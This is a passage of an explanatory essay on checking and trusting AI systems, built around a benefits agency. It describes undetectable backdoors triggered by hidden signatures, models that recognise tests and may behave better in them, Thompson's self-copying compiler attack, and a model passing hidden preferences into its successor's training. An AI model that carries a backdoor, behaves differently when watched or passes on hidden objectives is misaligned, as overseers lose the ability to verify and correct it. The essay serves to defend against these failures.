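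In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary leading models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for the cancelled training into tools for modelling and proof.

Ammann has since taken over as director. In her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, she acknowledged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to have large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct, starting with cybersecurity. In June it was inviting applications from teams to build verified security components and teams to attack them. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027 and has not yet shown whether the method works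 on the scale Ammann wants.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers can often specify what secure software must never do. In an earlier American programme, verified software, including a small operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people aboard. Verifying such software took people a great deal of work, and AI could now do much of it.

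Ammann notes that as AI does more of the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Someone who cheats skillfully enough can defeat some kinds of checking entirely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) showed how a dishonest developer could add a *backdoor*, a secret way to change a model's answer.

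In one construction, the altered model checks whether some small details of the input, such as the last digits of several figures, form a valid digital signature on the rest. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Anyone with the secret key can prepare an application that the model will approve, but the agency could run tests for centuries without finding a valid signature.

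This result applies to any model that the tester can examine only from outside, provided that nobody can forge the signatures. An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks the signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, in which the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. It hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. They proved this only for certain simple training methods that rely on random features, not for today's large language models, and again under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem concerns deliberate backdoors, so it does not estimate how often a model acquires a hidden objective by accident.

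In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues found that users can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, and a backdoor corrupts the answer for 17. The user picks a random number, say 95, and asks the model about 95 and about 112, which is 17 + 95. She can then get the right answer for 17 without asking the model about it, by subtracting the first answer from the second: 336 − 285 = 51.

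The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it works only if the right answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Nobody knows of such a pattern for judging whether a payslip is adequate evidence. The agency is better protected if caseworkers keep deciding a random sample of cases independently.

### Models that recognise tests

In Apollo's tests of Astra, the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of another model because that model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

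In measurements from 2025, leading models could already tell test transcripts from real ones at well above chance, and the ability grew with model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to look for the distinction inside six models. In each model, a probe at the best layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The separation is far from perfect, and a model might not act on the distinction.

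The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to openly available reasoning models and found small effects at most. The results may differ because recognising a test and changing behaviour in response are separate abilities.

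If a model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, more testing may not help. Suppose it would misbehave in 1% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate will be 0.1%, and running ten times as many tests will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1%.

The caseworkers' random sample partly avoids this problem because it consists of live applications, with no artificial tests for the system to recognise. A developer checking whether a model would help with a biological weapon cannot wait for real cases, so it depends much more on realistic tests.

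### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that verifying advanced AI is mathematically impossible, and cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no single program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checking program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever refuse a claimant. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any program P ever finishes. Somebody could write a new program that runs P silently and refuses a claimant only if P finishes, then check whether the new program ever refuses one. But Alan Turing showed that no program can work out, for every P, whether P finishes.

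*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that any non-trivial alignment property of a sufficiently general AI is undecidable. This conclusion is too broad if it means that nobody could prove anything important about a particular system. Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but people often prove things about individual programs, including seL4. A buyer can also require proof-carrying code, so she doesn't need a checker that can judge every program.

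*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should build guarantees into a system's design, because nobody can verify arbitrary models after the fact. Large language models are hard to verify in practice because they are so large and lack a specification. Their possible inputs are finite but far too many to test.

### Which tasks favour the checker

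More capable AI can help the checker by writing proofs, finding mistakes and pointing to evidence. Greater capability can also help the system being checked hide mistakes or make bad advice sound convincing. Which effect matters more depends on the task.

| Task | What greater capability mainly helps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a formal statement | The checker | The system writes the longer proof, and a small program checks it |
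| Software with a specification | The checker, if people write and test the specification | The system can prove more of the code, but may also find loopholes in a careless specification |
| Finding mistakes in a long document | The checker, if a second model can point to the passage | A person has to judge one passage instead of the whole document |
| Reading a payslip | Neither, much | The right figure is on the payslip, whichever system reads it |
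| Long-term advice | The system | The advice becomes more persuasive, while the outcome still takes years to appear |
| Showing that a model has no hidden objective | The system | A more capable model may recognise more tests and write down less of its reasoning |

Long-term advice is hard to check even when nobody is trying to deceive. Suppose version 5 recommends closing three local offices and moving their staff to the phones. Five years later, claims have fallen by 10%. People may have needed less help, or they may have given up because they could not get through. The managers cannot rerun the five years with the offices open. They could close one office before deciding about the others, and ask version 5 for predictions they can check sooner, such as how long callers will be waiting six months later. If the waiting time doubles, they can reopen the office.

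The managers can use the same payment calculator for version 5, because it checks the sum regardless of which system produced it. They can also repeat the test for wrongful refusals with 1,000 applications that neither the supplier nor version 4.2 has seen. They will learn less than before from the search for a hidden objective, because researchers measured their test's 95% catch rate on older models, and a model that is better at recognising tests may also be better at passing that one.

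## What still has to be taken on trust

The payment calculator that checks version 4.2 will also check version 5, but the managers have to trust the calculator. An engineer wrote its code, another program translated the code for the computer, and the managers have examined neither the code nor that program. Every other check they have arranged also moves their trust from the supplier to somebody or something else, and whether they gain anything depends on who or what that is.

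### Thompson's compiler

The classic demonstration is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A *compiler* translates it into an executable, the machine code that a computer runs and that hardly anyone reads. A compiler is also a program, often written in the language it translates, so programmers use the old compiler to translate the source code of the new one. Thompson builds his attack in three stages.

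1. **A program can copy itself.** It is possible to write a program that prints its own source code exactly, along with any amount of extra material.
2. **A compiler can retain something that is no longer in its source code.** Thompson wanted his compiler to accept the symbol "\v" for a character whose code number is 11. He wrote the number into the source code once and compiled it. After that he could replace the number with the symbol, because the existing compiler already translated "\v" as 11. The number was then nowhere in the source code, yet every later compiler inherited it.
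3. **An attacker can hide a flaw the same way.** He adds two pieces of code to the compiler. One puts a secret password into the login program whenever someone compiles it. The other puts both pieces back whenever someone compiles the compiler. He compiles this version once, then deletes both pieces from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, yet recompiling both from that clean source will reproduce the attack. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have hidden the flaw at a lower level, such as the processor's built-in instructions, where it would be even harder to find.

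Ken Thompson really did build a compiler with a self-copying backdoor, though it never left his organisation. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time somebody recompiled it. Its users noticed and experimented until they broke the part that copied itself, but Thompson was not sure they ever realised what it was.

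### Comparing two compilers

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) describes a practical way to detect the attack, based on an idea of Henry Spencer's. The user needs a compiler's source code S, a suspect executable A that supposedly came from S, and a second compiler T.

1. Compile S with T. The result, X, is a compiler that should do what S describes.
2. Compile S again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
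3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X will usually differ greatly from A, because T produces different machine code. But X and an untampered A both follow the instructions in S, so they should translate S into identical machine code. If A contains Thompson's attack, Y will differ from A because it lacks the attack. The method works only if the compiler described by S always gives the same output for the same input.

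T can have faults, or even be malicious, as long as nothing in it affects this test. The user can choose T after the attacker has finished, or write it herself. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method, used it to catch a deliberately corrupted compiler, and applied it to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. If the user replaced A with T, she would have to trust T completely. Because she uses T to check A, an attacker has to corrupt both.

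A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read it. A match is also weak evidence if the compilers are too alike. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for building a whole operating system from source, got identical files on three different systems, but all three used versions of GCC. They later repeated the test with another compiler. Hardware is even harder to check, because nobody has a convenient way to compare two chips bit by bit. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a processor sabotaged in a way that a single factory employee could have carried out.

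Evron (2009) remarked in a mailing-list discussion of the method, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, that the problem could continue up and down the chain forever, until at some point you take something on blind faith. "Blind" seems too strong, because although the user has no proof that T is clean, she has reason to think that whoever corrupted A did not also corrupt T, which she chose later.

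### Experts who rely on other experts

The managers can't read a compiler's source code, so they have to take an expert's word for what is in it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that experts are in a similar position. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

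Hardwig argues that we can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if we have good reason to believe that someone else has it. If we doubt that person, we can ask another expert about her, but then we rely on the second expert. Somebody who refused to rely on anyone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than other people. In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he stressed that such reliance depends on the expert's honesty as well as her competence.

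This rules out an agency that takes nobody's word for anything. It doesn't mean that one expert is as good a bet as another. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman replies that a novice who can't follow two experts' reasons may still have reasons for thinking that one of them is better informed. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, including how each answers the other's objections
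- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified people think of each expert's competence
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Suppose an auditor tells the managers that her search for a hidden objective was inadequate, and the supplier's consultant says it was adequate. The managers can't judge the search themselves, but they can find out that the supplier pays the consultant, notice that he never answers the auditor's main objection, and ask how well each of them did at finding faults planted in models. O'Neill recommends this sort of evidence of honesty and competence.

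A consultant who answers quickly may just be a practised speaker, as Goldman warns, and it can take some expertise to tell whether he answered the objection or changed the subject. Counting how many experts agree is also risky. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement seems to add nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this holds in general, and he may be right, since a follower can sometimes be competent to spot the leader's mistakes. But agreement among ten auditors who all read the same summary from the supplier is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten who each examined the model.

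### When checking does harm

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that checking can damage the work it is supposed to protect. Auditing had spread through British public life, including hospitals and universities. Because auditors could seldom judge the quality of teaching or treatment directly, they often examined the organisation's own system for controlling quality, and organisations learned to produce what auditors could examine.

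Power describes two ways this goes wrong. In one, the records stop reflecting the work. The agency could have a perfect record showing that caseworkers kept every refusal open for six minutes, while some of them spent that time doing something else. In the other, people start to treat whatever the audit measures as their job. If the contract counts only wrongful refusals, the supplier can meet its target by having the system return every difficult application marked "cannot decide". The refusal rate would look excellent, but the claimants affected, probably those with the most complicated lives, would wait weeks for an answer.

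The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a different objection in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021). Experts often have reasons that outsiders can't follow without the same training. If experts must justify every decision to the public, they may invent reasons that the public will accept, as O'Neill had already warned, or they may start making only decisions that are easy to explain. A caseworker with twenty years' experience might suspect from an oddly cheerful letter that a relative is controlling the claimant's money. If she has to justify a home visit on a form with no box for that kind of suspicion, she may stop making such visits.

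Nguyen accepts that people also need transparency, because experts can be biased or corrupt, and he doesn't think the conflict ever goes away. Neither he nor Power shows how often the harm outweighs the benefit. In Gujarat, where auditors measured smoke, researchers changed who paid the auditors, and the better auditing that resulted reduced pollution. The danger is greatest where what people care about is hard to measure, as it is for much of the agency's work.

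Nguyen argues for protecting trained people, and it's not obvious that an AI system should have the same protection. The caseworker's colleagues know the history of her hunches, whereas version 4.2 has to be tested before it is given discretion. The loss he describes can still occur, though. Kirchner and colleagues measured a small example, the "legibility tax", in which a model solved fewer problems after it was trained to write solutions that a weaker checker could follow.

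O'Neill's alternative in the Reith Lectures is *intelligent accountability*. She wants people to explain their successes and failures to others who have enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. Institutions should keep some freedom to run themselves in ways that suit their work, and their reports should not be reduced to a standard set of performance figures.

At the agency, a retired tribunal judge and two caseworkers from elsewhere might read 30 randomly chosen files in full each month, talk to the staff involved and publish what they think. At 45 minutes a file, this would take about 68 hours a month between them. They could notice the cheerful letter, or a pattern of difficult cases coming back undecided. They might also be too kind to fellow professionals, so the managers should keep the test on 1,000 old applications as well. The supplier's engineers should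 also have to answer the panel's questions. The system's own account of its reasons can't replace the engineers' answers, because that account is more output to check.

### The agency's account

The managers now write down what each check does for them. The third column is their residual trust.

| Check | No longer taken on trust | Still taken on trust | Who could check that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 1,000 old applications | The supplier's claim about wrongful refusals | The staff who marked the correct outcomes, and that next year's applications will be similar | A tribunal judge who marks a sample again; staff who repeat the test on new cases |
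| Outside audit | The supplier's account of how it trained and tested the model | The auditor's skill and honesty, and that the supplier showed her everything relevant | A second team with the same access |
| Hardware attestation | The supplier's word for which version is running | The chip maker and the data centre's staff | Researchers who attack the same chip; an inspector of the seals |
| Zero-knowledge proof, once one can handle a full application | The chip and its owner | The proof checker, and whoever says which fingerprint belongs to version 4.2 | Programmers who write a second checker; the auditor, who printed the fingerprint |
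| Search of the model's internals | That good behaviour in tests reflects the model's objectives, in part | The researchers, and that their catch rate applies to this model | Another team that plants faults for them to find |
| Formal proof for the payment software | The programmer who wrote it | The author of the specification, and the proof checker | Claimants' advisers; a proof checker by other authors |
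| Caseworker's review | The system's reading of the payslip | The attention and knowledge of the person who reads it | A supervisor who plants known mistakes |
| Limits on permissions | The system's motives, for actions the gatekeeper blocks | The gatekeeper, and anyone who can change its rules | Outside testers |

The last column could go on forever, since somebody could also check the tribunal judge. The managers can stop when the next check would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. They could reasonably stop at someone who gains nothing from a wrong answer and whose mistakes others have a fair chance of noticing.

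The table also shows that several checks can depend on the same person. The managers may hire one auditor to examine the training records, print the fingerprint and search the internals. If she is careless or too friendly with the supplier, all three checks fail. METR admitted that Anthropic's redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement more than it should, and an agency that relies on one auditor would have a similar problem. The agency should give at least one of these jobs to someone else.

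### When a smaller trusted base is a gain

A smaller trusted base is usually better because fewer things can go wrong. If a check needs ten parts to work, and each independently works 99% of the time, the whole check works about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). With three such parts, it works about 97% of the time. Simple parts are also easier to get right. These are the reasons to rely on a small proof checker rather than a large program that searches for proofs.

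Whether people can inspect a trusted component matters as well as its size. A secret key inside a chip is tiny, but a benefits agency can't look at it, whereas anyone with the skill can read Lean's kernel. Openness helps only if competent people look, and few people would study the agency's payment rules unless the agency paid them or they advised claimants.

Adding a part can also make a check stronger. A user of Wheeler's method relies on two compilers instead of one, and is safer because either can expose a problem in the other. A second auditor who repeats the first one's work helps in the same way, but one who examines a different part of the system adds another way to fail, because both auditors then have to be right. A second compiler or auditor helps less if it is likely to make the same mistakes as the first.

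### Checkers that share a blind spot

Suppose a caseworker misses 10% of the system's mistakes, and so does a second AI model that rereads each file. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same mistakes, they still miss 10% together, and the second check is a waste of money. In general, when each misses a fraction *p* of the mistakes and the correlation between their misses is ρ,

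share that both miss = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two checks each miss 10% of errors (*p*) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ), both will miss the same 5.5% of errors. That share can fall below 1% if each check is good at catching what the other misses.

Programmers learned this from an experiment published in 1986. Engineers had hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most of the programs produced. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every program on a million test cases.

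Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. At those failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once. Several students had forgotten that when three points lie on a straight line, the vertex of the angle can be at the end or in the middle. The programs with shared faults came from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote one of them.

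Knight and Leveson said that voting might still work, only less well than the theory predicted. A vote among all 27 programs would have been right every time, because on each case at least 19 of them were correct. But hardly anyone could afford 27 versions. Language models have changed that, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again.

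AI models seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges, built from five openly available models, which of two answers was better, and compared their choices with an answer key. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By a standard formula, the ten together carried about as much independent evidence as 3.5 judges:

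10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

The more accurate judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because three accurate judges would all be marked wrong whenever the key was wrong.

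Studies disagree about whether choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors than others did. Hossain and colleagues found that the company made almost no difference among the leading models they tested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different kind of AI judge.

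Weaker models shared few errors with the leading ones, so adding five of them to a panel of six leading models doubled the amount of independent evidence. This raised the panel's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%, which suggests that a checker that makes different mistakes from the others is useful only if it doesn't make too many.

The agency can measure this itself. It gives the caseworkers and the second model the same files with planted mistakes, and counts how many mistakes both miss. If each misses 10 in 100 and both miss the same 6, the second model catches only 4 of the 10 mistakes the caseworkers miss. It would catch 9 if its errors were independent of theirs.

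### AI that builds the tools for checking AI

Shared blind spots matter more when the AI being checked also helps to build the checks. Suppose the supplier uses version 4.2 to write the payment software, its specification and its tests. If the model misunderstands an exception for foster carers, the same mistake may appear in all three, and every test will pass. The agency should have its own lawyer work out some cases by hand from the published rules before seeing the model's version.

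Anthropic's Claude helped to build FlashProve, which could one day certify Claude's answers. This isn't evidence of sabotage, and an honest mistake is much more likely. Wheeler's approach is useful against both, so someone outside Anthropic could write a second checker from the published protocol, without Claude, and see whether the two disagree. People can also use tools that are older than the model. A proof checker from 2020 may have bugs, but a model trained in 2026 can't have added anything to it, provided someone confirms that the copy dates from 2020.

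Neither method works for training a new model. If version 4.2 helps choose the training examples for version 5, it could pass on a preference that no one reading the examples would notice, much as Thompson's compiler passed on the password. Wheeler's test depends on building the same thing twice and getting identical files. If another model chose the examples, version 5 would turn out different even if nothing was wrong.

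The supplier could have people redo a random sample of the selections and look for a pattern in the disagreements, but this might not reveal a subtle preference. The managers should therefore ask what part, if any, version 4.2 played in training version 5. If version 4.2 chose the examples, any doubt they still have about its objectives also applies to version 5.
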